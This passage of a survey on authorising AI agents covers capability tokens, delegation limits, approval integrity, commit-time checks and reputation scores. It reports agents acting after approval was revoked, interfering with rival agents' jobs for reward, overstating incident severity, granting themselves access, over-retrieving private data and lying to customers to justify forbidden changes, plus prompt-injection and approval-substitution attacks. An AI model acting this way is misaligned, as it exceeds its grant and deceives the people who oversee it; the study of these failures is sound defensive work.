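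With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, AgentCap also completed more tasks than Progent (78.35 per cent against 68.04 per cent without attacks). A model wrote Progent's rules during each task, and Progent often refused legitimate calls because the rules allowed only the argument values that the model had predicted.

AgentCap had an advantage in these tests because Suresh and Gao wrote its policies by hand from the benchmarks' own tool and task descriptions, though they finalised the policies before running the tests. An organisation rarely has such a complete list of its future tasks. Each result also comes from a single run. Some attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o targeted only the text of the reply, which a check on tool calls cannot stop. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect, or a data field not labelled as untrusted.

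A short lifetime and a small budget alone would not have achieved these results. In a separate test scenario, a baseline with only those two limits allowed eight calls before its budget ran out, while AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls and completed the legitimate work.

### Passing a permission to another agent

An agent that holds an AgentCap token can delegate some of its authority within the same session. Let a be the action, r the resource, b the budget, e the expiry time and d the number of further delegations allowed. A child token, marked with a prime, is valid only if

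a′ = a, r′ = r, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

Suppose the report assistant may read the refunds table three times in the next hour and may delegate down two levels. It can give the reviewing agent one read in the next ten minutes, with at most one further delegation, but it cannot give two hours of access or access to a different table. The number of further delegations allowed, d, falls at every step, so the chain must end. When the reviewing agent uses its token, the gateway checks every link back to the original, and one revoked link invalidates the whole chain. In controlled tests, AgentCap refused all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

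This form of attenuation is fairly rigid because the resource must stay the same. If the assistant may read a whole table, it can't pass on access to only the third-quarter rows. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between agents run by separate organisations to future work.

Agents from separate organisations first need to establish who they are dealing with. Proposals for authenticated delegation, such as the one South, Marro and colleagues published in 2025, use identity protocols to link a user, an agent and the scopes the user has given it. A partner company's server could then verify that the assistant acts for a particular sales manager. SAGA, which Syros, Suri and colleagues published in 2026, focuses on contact between agents. According to Zhou and Zhang, SAGA separates permission to contact an agent from permission for the requests that follow, checks that tokens are valid, and limits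 the number of requests.

Authenticated delegation shows for whom an agent acts, while SAGA restricts which agents may interact and how much. AgentCap's tokens are narrower than either because each covers one action on one resource, but they depend on a single policy engine that everyone involved trusts. Even if a service knew exactly who was asking, it would still have to enforce limits on each operation.

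### One purchase and two agents

AgentCap's narrowing rule compares each child token with its parent, but not the children with one another. An example from Zhou and Zhang shows why this can matter. A user authorises an agent to buy one item, say a printer. The agent delegates the task to two purchasing agents, A and B, and permits each to buy one. Both stay within their own limits, yet together they can buy

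1 + 1 = 2 printers,

which is one more than the user allowed. Both tokens are genuine and neither agent has misbehaved.

A shared record of the task's limit prevents this. Before an agent orders a quantity q, it must reserve that quantity, and the system grants the reservation only if

bought + reserved + q ≤ limit.

The system has to check the total and record the reservation in one indivisible step. Otherwise both agents could find the last printer available and each reserve it.

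| Event | Bought | Reserved | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task begins | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent A reserves one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent B asks for one and gets a refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A's order times out, with the outcome unknown | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The shop confirms A's order | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the shop may have accepted the order before the connection failed, so releasing the reservation could let B buy a second printer. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the quantity reserved until the shop confirms what happened. ToolFence treats calls with unknown outcomes the same way.

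A retry by agent A poses the same danger. Conventional software gives each order a fixed identifier, so that a shop with duplicate detection can recognise a repeat. After the timeout, an agent may instead choose another shop or split the order, and the new request would not carry the old identifier. The shared reservation still prevents a second purchase, as long as the agents cannot buy anything without one.

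### When the approved action is not the one that runs

A token can also fail to match what the user agreed to. *What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) examines approval prompts in which the user reads a summary written by the agent. An agent hijacked by hidden instructions can describe a harmless settings change while running something else. The security firm Checkmarx demonstrated this in 2025.

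Weng proposes a standard called consent integrity, modelled on the rule for digital signatures that people should sign exactly what they see. It has four requirements:

- Trusted software outside the agent produces the description from the real action.
- The description includes the facts that matter for security, such as where data will go.
- The agent cannot alter the prompt or answer it.
- Only the exact action described may run under the approval.

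For the last requirement, Weng's prototype computes a fingerprint of the approved action and blocks any action whose fingerprint differs. It blocked all three substitutions in the test. This protection depends on every action passing through the prototype and on the agent being unable to interfere with the prompt, but the prototype doesn't enforce either condition.

Producing an accurate description was much harder. Weng tested the prototype on 1,330 documented ways to abuse ordinary computer programs. It flagged 90.0 per cent of them, but could explain the danger in only 405 cases and marked the other 792 as impossible to inspect. The remaining 10.0 per cent passed without a prompt, all through programs on the prototype's trusted list. The prototype also marked 87.0 per cent of 28,798 example normal commands as impossible to inspect. At that rate, users would face so many prompts that they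 would probably start to approve them by reflex, as Claude Code's users appear to do. A longer trusted list would reduce needless prompts but let more abuse through.

An accurate description can also become outdated. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* uses the term "stale consent" for an approved call whose effect changes before it runs. For example, a user approves sending a report to a mailing list that contains only Alice, and someone then adds Bob. The call and its arguments have not changed, so the fingerprint still matches. The paper proposes EffectGuard, which tries out risky actions first and asks for approval of the effect.

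### Checking authority at the moment of the effect

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes commit-time authorisation, in which the service that carries out an action checks that the action is authorised at the last point where it can still withhold the effect. Five conditions must hold at that point, illustrated here with the email to Alice.

| Condition | What must be true | In the example |
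|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact effect | Nobody has withdrawn approval to send this draft to Alice |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | Alice still works for the partner company, and the draft has not changed |
| Dependencies | Required earlier steps are complete | The reviewing agent has finished |
| Binding | The request matches the approved effect | The recipient and the content are the approved ones |
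| Eligibility | This branch of the work is still active | The user has not cancelled the delivery |

All five facts must belong to the same justification. Suppose finance approves version 7 of the draft. The assistant revises it to version 8, and finance approves that version too but later withdraws the second approval. A system that checked each condition separately would find a live approval (for version 7) and an up-to-date draft (version 8), and it would send a draft that nobody currently approves. If C is the set of available justifications, the rule is therefore

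authorised ⇔ there is one J in C for which all five conditions hold.

The rule also benefits the user. If one approval has lapsed but another complete approval covers the same effect, the action can still go ahead.

The service must check the approval and act on it in one indivisible step, because otherwise someone could revoke the approval between the two. This is difficult when finance's approval system and the mail service are separate. In that case, the approval system issues a single-use reservation that covers only the exact effect and expires quickly, and the mail service uses it up as it sends the message. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar design, in which the system marks a permission as used in a central record before the action runs.

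Such a reservation remains usable until it expires, even if finance revokes the original approval in the meantime. If the reservation lasts for a time τ and each system's clock is within ε of the correct time, it remains usable for at most τ + 2ε after the revocation. A shorter τ reduces this delay, but more reservations for legitimate actions then expire unused.

Santos-Grueiro's implementation, CommitGate, added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. The overhead is greater when workers compete for the same record. When 16 workers tried to change one record at once, one succeeded and the other 15 failed because the first change made their approvals out of date. Each of those 15 would need a new approval.

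### Seventeen flaws in released products

To show that the problem occurs in practice, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In these advisories, vendors describe flaws they have fixed.

In 12 cases, the product did something the approval had never covered, even though nothing had changed since the approval was given. Cursor ran a command with arguments that the approval prompt had hidden. Claude Code users could approve an add-on at one fixed version but receive the latest code from a branch with the same name. In several OpenClaw cases, approval of one command also allowed the use of a different program, folder or machine.

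In the other five cases, the approval stayed in force after something changed. For example, OpenClaw ran an approved script after someone had rewritten it, and carried out a queued action after an administrator had tightened the policy. Vendors classified four of these five cases, and none of the 12, as errors of timing between check and use. An expiry date would not have helped with the 12, because the approval was wrong for the action from the start.

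The collection does not show how common such flaws are, because 13 of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw and Santos-Grueiro chose which ones fitted his definition. But he found the same gap in two popular toolkits for building agents. LangChain's approval feature and the OpenHands software kit both run a call once a person has approved it, without checking again whether the approval is still valid.

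### What agents did after a silent change

Santos-Grueiro tested whether agents notice that their authority has gone and stop, using five models on 18 simulated office and software tasks. The instructions told each agent to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact it depended on. The agent received either no signal, a notice with its next result, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows in how many runs the agent completed an unauthorised change when the system did not check for one.

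| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's own safety filter refused many of the runs, so its results cover a selected group of tasks.

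Some of the failures in the first column were not due to carelessness, because the agents had no tool that could reveal when the owner withdrew an approval without a signal. They could have discovered some of the other changes by rereading the data, but each model still completed more than half of those tasks without authority. The stronger models almost always obeyed a notice. The status tool helped only agents that used it, and only GPT-5.6 Sol usually did, in 34 of 36 runs. Most of Qwen's failures in runs with a notice happened because it sent the change together with the preparatory step, before the notice could reach it.

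In a second experiment, agents built with OpenHands had to fix a bug, test the code and publish it to a live system. In some runs the owner silently or visibly revoked permission to publish after the agent had read the approval, and in others nobody revoked anything. When the revocation was silent and nothing checked the approval, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to the live system in all 12 runs. Their code passed its tests, so a measure of task success would have counted all 12 runs as successes. With commit-time authorisation, the service refused every attempt to publish after a silent revocation. The agent then published to a separate test system, which it had permission to use, in 11 of these 12 runs and stopped in the other. When the revocation was visible, the three models used the test system in all 12 runs. The instructions had named this alternative, so the result shows that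 these agents can accept a refusal when they have another permitted option. Qwen and Gemma mostly failed to reach the publishing stage, even when nobody revoked anything.

Better models would not remove the need for the final check. In the LangChain tests, the owner changed something after the agent asked to write but before the software ran the call. The model had no turn in that interval, so it could not react. The ordinary version ran all 28 of these writes without authority, while the protected version blocked them all.

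The protection still depends on people describing the conditions correctly. If a policy omits Alice's employment as a condition, the service will send her the report after she has left. If the policy includes too many conditions, the service refuses harmless work. Santos-Grueiro's policy tied each approval to the whole record, so it rejected changes after someone had edited a field unrelated to the task.

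### What revocation cannot undo

The effect of revoking a permission depends on how far the action has gone. Before the agent submits a request, a check made just as the action is about to take effect can still stop it. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking the agent's credential after submission does not cancel the request, and that only the service carrying it out can do so. If the user revokes permission before it is clear whether agent A's order for a printer went through, A can't retry, but the printer from the first order may still arrive. The system therefore has to keep a record of the order and ask the shop about it, even after the permission is gone.

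Revocation may also leave access in place by design. VERA, another system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, records delegations as a graph and lets an agent keep its access while at least one independent chain of permission remains valid. If both sales and finance have authorised the reviewing agent to read the refunds table, the agent can still read it after sales withdraws permission. To cut the agent off completely, a user has to know about every chain.

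Revoking access to data stops only future reads, so copies the assistant has already made need their own restrictions, such as the labels in Fides. Some systems repair mistakes with a compensating action, such as returning a second printer to the shop. A disclosure can't be undone this way, so permission to send the figures to Alice needs a stricter check beforehand than permission to read them.

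## How do trust and reputation scores affect what an agent may do?

The checks described so far judge one action at a time. A trust score rates the agent itself, and the system uses it to decide how much the agent may do before a person has to review its actions. AgentCap, for example, requires a score of at least 0.8 before it issues an agent a token for sending money. Finance could then check how the report assistant handled similar data in the past, instead of relying on the assistant's own explanation of why it needs the refunds table.

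### What a score can draw on

Recorded outcomes are a service's own log of what an agent did and how it turned out. The agent cannot slant this log, but the log contains only what someone chose to measure. In Santos-Grueiro's experiment, for example, a log of test results would have favoured the agents that published code without permission.

Finance can use ratings from other parties to judge an agent it has never dealt with, but raters have motives of their own. Yu and Singh, in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, cite research on eBay in which ratings were almost always positive. Buyers' and sellers' ratings also tended to match, which suggests that people returned favours and retaliated. Language models may also lean towards positive ratings. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, by Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), simulated agents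 that could gossip about one another preferred to pass on praise. Reputation did help these agents to keep cooperating in three games that reward selfish play, but the games involved no decisions about access.

A signed credential is a statement whose signature proves who issued it and that nobody has altered it. It might state that an agent belongs to the sales department or passed an audit in June, but it does not show how the agent will behave. A draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a standard for a public registry of agents, says that cryptography can link a description to an agent but cannot guarantee that the advertised abilities work or are harmless.

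Behaviour in the current session, such as refused calls or an unusual recipient, is the most recent evidence and the only kind that can reveal a hijacked agent during the task. But an assistant may behave perfectly until it is about to send the figures to Bob.

### The beta reputation formula

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a simple way to turn outcomes into a score for online marketplaces:

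score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2).

The result is the average of a beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each success rate is given the outcomes so far. The added numbers make every rate from 0 to 1 equally plausible before any outcome. A newcomer therefore scores 1/2 = 0.5, and an agent with eight good and two bad outcomes scores 9/12 = 0.75.

| Good | Bad | Score | Standard deviation |
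|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.79 | 0.04 |

The last column measures the remaining uncertainty. Two successes earn the same score as eight successes and two failures, so a system that stores only the score can't distinguish a short record from a long one.

Jøsang and Ismail also reduce the weight of reports from sources with a weak record of their own. Suppose a partner company reports G good and B bad outcomes for the assistant, and the partner's own record is g good and b bad. The number of good outcomes that count is then

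2gG / ((b + 2)(G + B + 2) + 2g),

and the same expression with B in place of the first G gives the bad ones. If both records are eight good and two bad, the partner's ten reports shrink to 2 good and 0.5 bad outcomes, and the assistant's score from them is 3/4.5 = 0.67 instead of 0.75. Reports from a source with no good outcomes count for nothing.

Old outcomes can also count for less over time. Before adding each new outcome, the system multiplies the earlier totals by a factor between 0 and 1. With a factor of 0.9, eight successes followed by two failures give a score of 0.66, while two failures followed by eight successes give 0.79. This discounting also limits how high a score can rise. At 0.9, the totals never add up to more than ten outcomes, so even a perfect agent stays below 11/12, or about 0.92, and no agent could qualify for a service that required 0.95.

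### Access tiers for the report assistant

Graduated authority means that an agent receives more freedom as its record grows. Finance might set these tiers, with thresholds invented for this example:

| Score | Record needed | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | Any | Nothing until finance has investigated |
| 0.4 or more | Any | Read approved sales records; a person decides every further request |
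| 0.7 or more | 10 outcomes | Also read one quarter's refunds for an hour, if the task needs them |
| 0.9 or more | 50 outcomes | Also read other quarters' refunds, with spot checks afterwards |

A newcomer may read the sales records. The agent with eight good and two bad outcomes may also read the third-quarter refunds, but the agent with two successes may not yet. The assistant needs approval to email Alice at every tier.

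That exception follows a principle in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how people and agents should hand over tasks. They argue that irreversible actions need stricter limits than reversible ones. Under their proposal, work whose results are hard to verify needs either a trusted agent or expensive supervision. Tasks that require little background information can go to less trusted agents, because those tasks expose less private data. The proposal also warns that current models tend to be overconfident, so an agent's own estimate of its ability is weak evidence.

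An agent can use scores to decide which other agents to hire, how much they may spend and how often to check their work. For example, an agent that needs printers might consider only purchasing agents that score above 0.7. It might cap a new agent's orders at a small sum and raise the cap as good deliveries accumulate. It might also check every order at first and later only one in ten. Checking less often weakens the evidence for the score, because fewer checks find fewer mistakes. If unchecked orders count as good outcomes, the reduced checking will itself raise the score.

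### Separate records for different kinds of work

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose keeping a "reputation card" for each kind of work an agent does. Each completed task adds an entry with the outcome, the date and the verification method. Among these methods, inspecting code with software ranks below running automated tests, which ranks below a review by experts who try to break the result. A policy engine reads only the card that fits the new task. It then chooses an agent, sets that agent's access to data and tools, and decides how closely to check its work.

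In one example, a client needs a security audit of a financial program that handles $10 million. Agent α has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate, verified by automated tests, but only ten security audits, checked by automated scanners. Agent β has 50 debugging tasks at 88 per cent and 30 security audits at 85 per cent, all verified by experts. A single score would probably favour α, whose debugging record alone gives 0.92 under the beta formula. The policy engine ignores debugging and prefers β, whose audit record gives about 0.83. It could reject α or require a larger deposit, which α would lose if it did poor work.

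Chishti and colleagues describe a concept and report no tests. Their verification scale is only a ranking, so it does not determine how many passed tests should outweigh one failed expert review. They list this as an open problem, along with how newcomers can build a record. Separate cards make the newcomer problem worse, because even an experienced agent starts without a record in each new kind of work.

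The cards also need to record behavior that bears on access decisions. An agent's success at debugging shows skill, but it doesn't show whether the agent handles confidential data with restraint. Finance would want a card showing whether the assistant had kept figures within the permitted group and stopped when its permission ended.

### Reputation that spreads through a network

Many agents will have few ratings from anyone. Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, fills the gap by passing reputation from agent to agent. The method extends PageRank, an algorithm that treats a web page as important if important pages link to it. In the simpler of TrustFlow's two versions, each agent has a separate reputation for each field, such as finance or medicine. For one field, the software repeatedly recalculates the reputation R of every agent j:

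R(j) = 0.85 × Σ w(i, j) R(i) + 0.15 × T(j) + C(j).

The sum runs over all agents i, and w(i, j) is the share of agent i's interactions in that field in which it calls on j. T(j) is a starting value taken from j's public material, and C(j) adds outside evidence, such as a reputation on another platform. The factor of 0.85 shrinks differences in every round, so the values settle. If reputable finance agents often use the report assistant, the assistant's reputation rises in finance but hardly changes in medicine.

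Seliuchenko tested TrustFlow on 50 agents with ten search queries. With the more elaborate version, 78 per cent of the top five results came from the right field. Four kinds of attack, including false endorsements between colluding agents, lowered this by at most 4 percentage points. That is only two of the 50 results across all ten queries, so the test is too small to show much about resistance to attack.

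The test also measured whether a search finds a finance agent for a finance question, not whether that agent uses its access safely. In TrustFlow, using an agent counts as endorsing it, so a badly handled task still adds to the agent's reputation unless someone files a complaint. A paid task counts three times as much as an unpaid one.

### A falling score that revokes permissions

Suresh and Gao use a score to take authority away. Every agent in AgentCap starts at 0.8 by default. After each normal outcome, the score t rises to t + 0.01(1 − t). After each anomaly, it falls to 0.7t. Three anomalies in a row therefore produce

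0.8 → 0.560 → 0.392 → 0.274.

The agent loses its write permissions after the second anomaly. After the third, the system revokes all its tokens and isolates it. Since the sample banking policy requires a score of 0.8 for payments, even one anomaly stops the agent from getting a new payment token. By the same rule, it would need 79 normal outcomes to get back from 0.560 to 0.8.

The beta formula reacts much more slowly. An agent with 800 good and 200 bad outcomes scores 0.799, and one more failure lowers this by less than 0.001. A long record is useful for choosing an agent before a task, but the score barely changes if the agent is hijacked during one. AgentCap's rule reacts quickly enough if the system recognises something the hijacked agent does as an anomaly.

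Anomalies include any call that AgentCap refuses, as well as completed calls that the surrounding software labels as abnormal. If the report assistant asks for the refunds table and the policy doesn't allow it, the refusal lowers its score, even though it was right to ask. Three such requests would isolate it. A system meant to encourage agents to ask for missing access would have to distinguish requests for permission from attempts to act without it.

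Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings of the rule. In every setting, the agent was isolated after between one and ten anomalies, and the one legitimate request in each trial still went through. These trials confirm that the rule works as designed, but not that it prevents harm. AgentCap's benchmark results cover the whole system, and no test measured how much of the protection came from the trust score.

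### A public registry that leaves scoring to its users

AgentCap's scores stay within one system. A partner company's agent would arrive at finance with no record there. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed a shared record on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly so that no single operator can delete entries. The standard went live on the main network of the blockchain Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe its three parts:

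- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes its services. The owner can transfer this identity to someone else.
- The Reputation Registry stores feedback from clients. Each entry has a number and up to two tags for what the number measures, such as "uptime". It can link to a file with details, including proof of payment. An agent's owner and operators cannot rate it. Clients can withdraw feedback, but the entry remains visible with a mark.
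- The Validation Registry is for independent checks, for example by someone who runs the job again. By mid-May 2026, Xiong and colleagues had found no working copy on the three main networks they studied.

The designers want more security when more is at stake. Client feedback might be enough for an agent that orders pizza, but one that helps with medical diagnosis would need stronger validation.

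ERC-8004 has no official formula for trust. An earlier draft limited feedback to scores from 0 to 100, but the deployed version accepts numbers on any scale. One client can submit a quality score of 95 and another a response time of 340 milliseconds, and averaging the two would be meaningless. Each service therefore needs its own rules. According to QuickNode (2026), its public explorer counts only values from 0 to 100 that clients have not withdrawn and whose main tag is on the explorer's list. According to the Docs.rs documentation for the software library *erc8004 0.4.0*, developers should name the reviewers they want to count whenever they request a summary, to avoid spam and false identities.

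This freedom lets finance rely only on reviewers it knows. But it gives little help to an organisation that knows no reviewers, which is the kind that most needs a shared record. Xiong and colleagues conclude that the Reputation Registry cannot currently serve as a trust signal, partly because coordinated fake reviewers are common. There may also be too few links for a method like TrustFlow, which depends heavily on the number of recorded interactions. The forum analysis *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that the feedback network is sparse and that agents rarely rate one another.

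### Does past conduct predict future conduct?

A score based on past outcomes helps only if the next outcome resembles them. The beta formula assumes that every outcome comes from the same source, with one unknown success rate. That assumption is roughly true of people, but it can suddenly stop being true of an agent.

An operator can replace the model behind the report assistant while its name, credentials and score stay the same. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that an agent's signature does not cover its model, even though agents can behave very differently with different models. Transferable identities create a similar problem because a buyer can acquire a record that someone else earned. A service could tie each record to a model version and give less weight to outcomes from earlier versions, but this would work only if the service could verify which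 model was running.

The task may also differ in what is at stake. Jøsang and Ismail recount how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from praising each other and partly from honest sales. The honest sales were evidence of how they behaved when they had little to gain from cheating. Jøsang and Ismail suggest giving more weight to feedback from valuable transactions. Similarly, ten accurate reports for internal use are weak evidence of how the assistant will treat staff comments in a report for a partner company.

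Prompt injection breaks the link between past and future within a single session. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of research on agent security, call the underlying problem a trust-authorisation mismatch: an agent's permissions stay fixed while its reliability changes with what it reads. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or, after reading a planted message, to extract password reset links. They propose to compare trust with risk before every action:

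safety margin = (trust in the agent's information × trust in its plan) / risk of the action.

A high margin lets the action run, a middling one sends it to the user, and a low one blocks it. Suppose actions run at a margin of 1.5 or more and go to the user between 1 and 1.5. The assistant's plan has a trust value of 0.8. Trust in its information starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.5 when it opens a record from an unknown source. Finance sets the risk at 0.4 for reading the refunds table and 0.6 for emailing Alice.

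| | Read the refunds table | Email Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Before the unknown record | 1.8, runs | 1.2, asks the user |
| After the unknown record | 1.0, asks the user | 0.67, blocked |

The assistant's long-term reputation is the same in both rows, and only the record's unknown source lowers the margin. All these values are invented, and a real system would need a reliable way to measure them. If a model estimated how far its own plan should be trusted, injected text could influence the estimate.

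Shi and colleagues also offer a proof that permissions fixed in advance must fail. They imagine an agent that runs an arbitrary program and deletes the system's files only if that program finishes. Software that could always predict whether the agent will delete the files could also predict whether any given program finishes, which is known to be impossible. This shows that nobody can certify every possible agent as safe beforehand, by analysis or by a trust score. But a checkpoint can refuse the delete call when the agent makes it, without having predicted it, so the proof doesn't count against fixed limits on what an agent can do.

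Such limits matter most when a score is wrong. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) argues that authorisation outside the model limits the damage an agent can do once an attacker has subverted it. If finance gave the report assistant's token wider access because of a high score, an attacker who subverts the assistant gets that access too.

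## Do agents misreport what they need or go beyond what they were granted?

An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody has attacked it. In the sales report task, the assistant could do so in four ways:

- It asks for more than the task needs, such as the whole finance database instead of the refunds table.
- It gives a false reason, for example that the user wants net sales when the user asked for gross sales.
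- It claims an approval that nobody gave, such as finance's consent.
- It acts outside the grant without asking, by reading the refunds table simply because its connection allows it.

Each of these can have several causes. The assistant may have misread the user's message and believe what it tells finance. It may know that it lacks permission but treat the missing approval as an obstacle to finishing the report. Or it may say something that its own information contradicts to get approval. Only the last of these is deliberate deception. A log of the agent's actions rarely shows which cause was responsible, so the most useful experiments change one fact, such as whether the agent knows the rule, and compare the results.

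### Acting outside the grant

Researchers have the most evidence about agents that act without asking. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks developed from 44 documented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. In the paper's opening example, a user asks which emails she could archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some of them. The test environment never blocks the forbidden action, so the outcome depends on whether the agent refrains from it. A simulated user answers the agent's questions and refuses any proposal that goes beyond the instructions.

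The researchers ran every task with four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent toolkits. The agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of the 6,864 runs, ranging from 10.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for GLM 5.3. Extra reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5 per cent) than under malicious instructions planted in their surroundings (17.6 per cent). The rate was similar whether the forbidden action would do direct harm (17.9 per cent) or not (20.8 per cent).

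Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for the others. This doesn't prove that asking prevents overreach, because some tasks may both prompt a question and make restraint easier. The overall rate is also a poor estimate for everyday work, since every task is based on a case in which an agent went too far. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites two other benchmarks, UnderSpecBench and OverEager, in which coding agents also often went beyond vague instructions.

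In *Permitted but Unauthorized*, Kanchi (2026) tested what leads an agent to overstep. Two agents running on the same model each had to prepare a software release on a shared system before a deadline. Written instructions specified which jobs belonged to each agent, but each agent's account could also cancel the other's jobs. This gap between instructions and permissions is common under role-based access control.

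Kanchi varied whether an agent's reward depended on outperforming the other agent, whether the list of possible actions included actions against the other agent's jobs, and whether the list stated the consequences of those actions. The table shows the number of runs, out of 52, in which an agent interfered with the other's work. Each row for unlisted actions combines two sets of 52 runs.

| Reward depends on | Actions against the other agent's jobs | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
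|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own result | Listed with consequences | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Beating the other agent | Not listed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beating the other agent | Listed | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Beating the other agent | Listed with consequences | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The agents had the same permissions and tools in every run, but they interfered only when the list included the action. In 347 of 396 cases of interference on the release system, the agent cited the reward or its standing against the other agent in its reasoning, so most cases probably did not result from confusion about who owned the job. The agents acted on purpose, but they did not have to deceive anyone because the system did not block the action.

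Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 runs. In one version of a second test, which used a queue of security incidents, Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5 each interfered in nine runs out of ten. About 88 per cent of the newer models' explanations cited harm or unfairness, while only about 28 per cent mentioned whose job it was, so these models might show less restraint when overstepping seems harmless. Kanchi also warns that Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was being tested. Both environments were simulations designed to give agents a reason to interfere, so the results can help identify what triggers overreach but don't measure how common it is.

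### Phone agents and permission pop-ups

An agent that operates a phone must respond to pop-ups asking for access to the microphone, contacts or other data. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) tested four models on these pop-ups. The researchers inserted pop-ups with four levels of relevance and risk into 67 tasks, for a total of 1,072 trials. For example, while the agent sets an alarm, the clock app asks for the microphone so that the user can stop alarms by voice. The task does not need this access, so the agent should refuse or ask the user.

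This study measures how agents grant apps access, not how they request access for themselves. An agent that accepts an unnecessary permission pop-up still exceeds its authority, because the user never delegated that choice.

In one comparison, the agents worked on calendar tasks, and the researchers changed only the name of the app in the pop-up. The agents accepted 26 of 32 pop-ups that appeared to come from the calendar app and none of 32 from a music app. They seem to have judged the request partly by whether the app matched the task, which is a poor guide to whether the task needs the permission. The name should have made little difference if they only wanted the pop-up out of the way. Changing the agents' instructions reduced needless approvals, but not reliably across models, and sometimes made agents refuse legitimate requests.

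### Two cases from industry

Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes a simpler case in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant that could file access requests. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant skipped the request and tried to grant the access itself. Nobody had told it to do this, and Vuppala attributes it to eagerness to help. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how an agent can bypass an approval process without making any false statement.

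In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". The company was also dissatisfied with how the model communicated back to the user. The remark is evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but it includes no error rates that would show how often the problem occurs.

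### Asking for more than the task needs

No published study appears to have counted how often agents, in ordinary work, request more access than a task needs. *From Approval to Abuse* (2026) examines overly broad permission requests by coding agents, but only where an attacker controls some of the project's files. AuthBench, which *DelegationBench* summarises, has coding agents write least-privilege file-access rules, then scores whether the rules allow enough access and how tightly they limit it. This tests whether an agent can judge what a task needs, which it must do to make an honest request.

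Other studies measure what agents take when they already have access. In *OverAct*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that all seven models they tested retrieved more private data than the user's request required. The best predictor of how much extra data they retrieved was the specificity of the request, while the setting that controls randomness in a model's output had little effect. The excess therefore looks like a consistent tendency rather than chance.

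*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines which tools eleven models choose for tasks that a tool with fewer privileges can complete. *FORTIS* (2026) identifies one mistake in such choices. When a request concerns several items, a model may assume it needs a tool with access to everything, although it could use a narrower tool once for each item. This error of judgement would probably also lead an agent to request more access than it needs, but none of these studies tests that directly.

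The closest case to an inflated claim of need is Kanchi's queue of security incidents. Two agents each had an incident to resolve, and both needed the same escalation slot, which went to the more severe incident. Each agent could set its own incident's severity, so it could take the slot by overstating it. Kanchi lists five such misreports in 240 runs in which a safeguard kept the agents away from each other's incidents, and one of the five caused the other agent to miss its deadline. Kanchi could detect the misreports only because the experiment specified the correct severity in advance. A real organisation often has no known correct severity to check against.

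### False reasons

Fayyazi and colleagues come closest to measuring directly how often agents give false reasons. They analysed published records of four models acting as airline customer service agents in the τ²-bench benchmark. The agents made 894 changes to bookings, of which 227 broke the airline's policy. Before 60 of these forbidden changes (26 per cent), the agent told the customer something false that made the change look permitted, such as that the booking was less than 24 hours old. The share is about 40 per cent after allowing for cases missed by the model used to detect false statements. The agents made no such statement before the 667 permitted changes.

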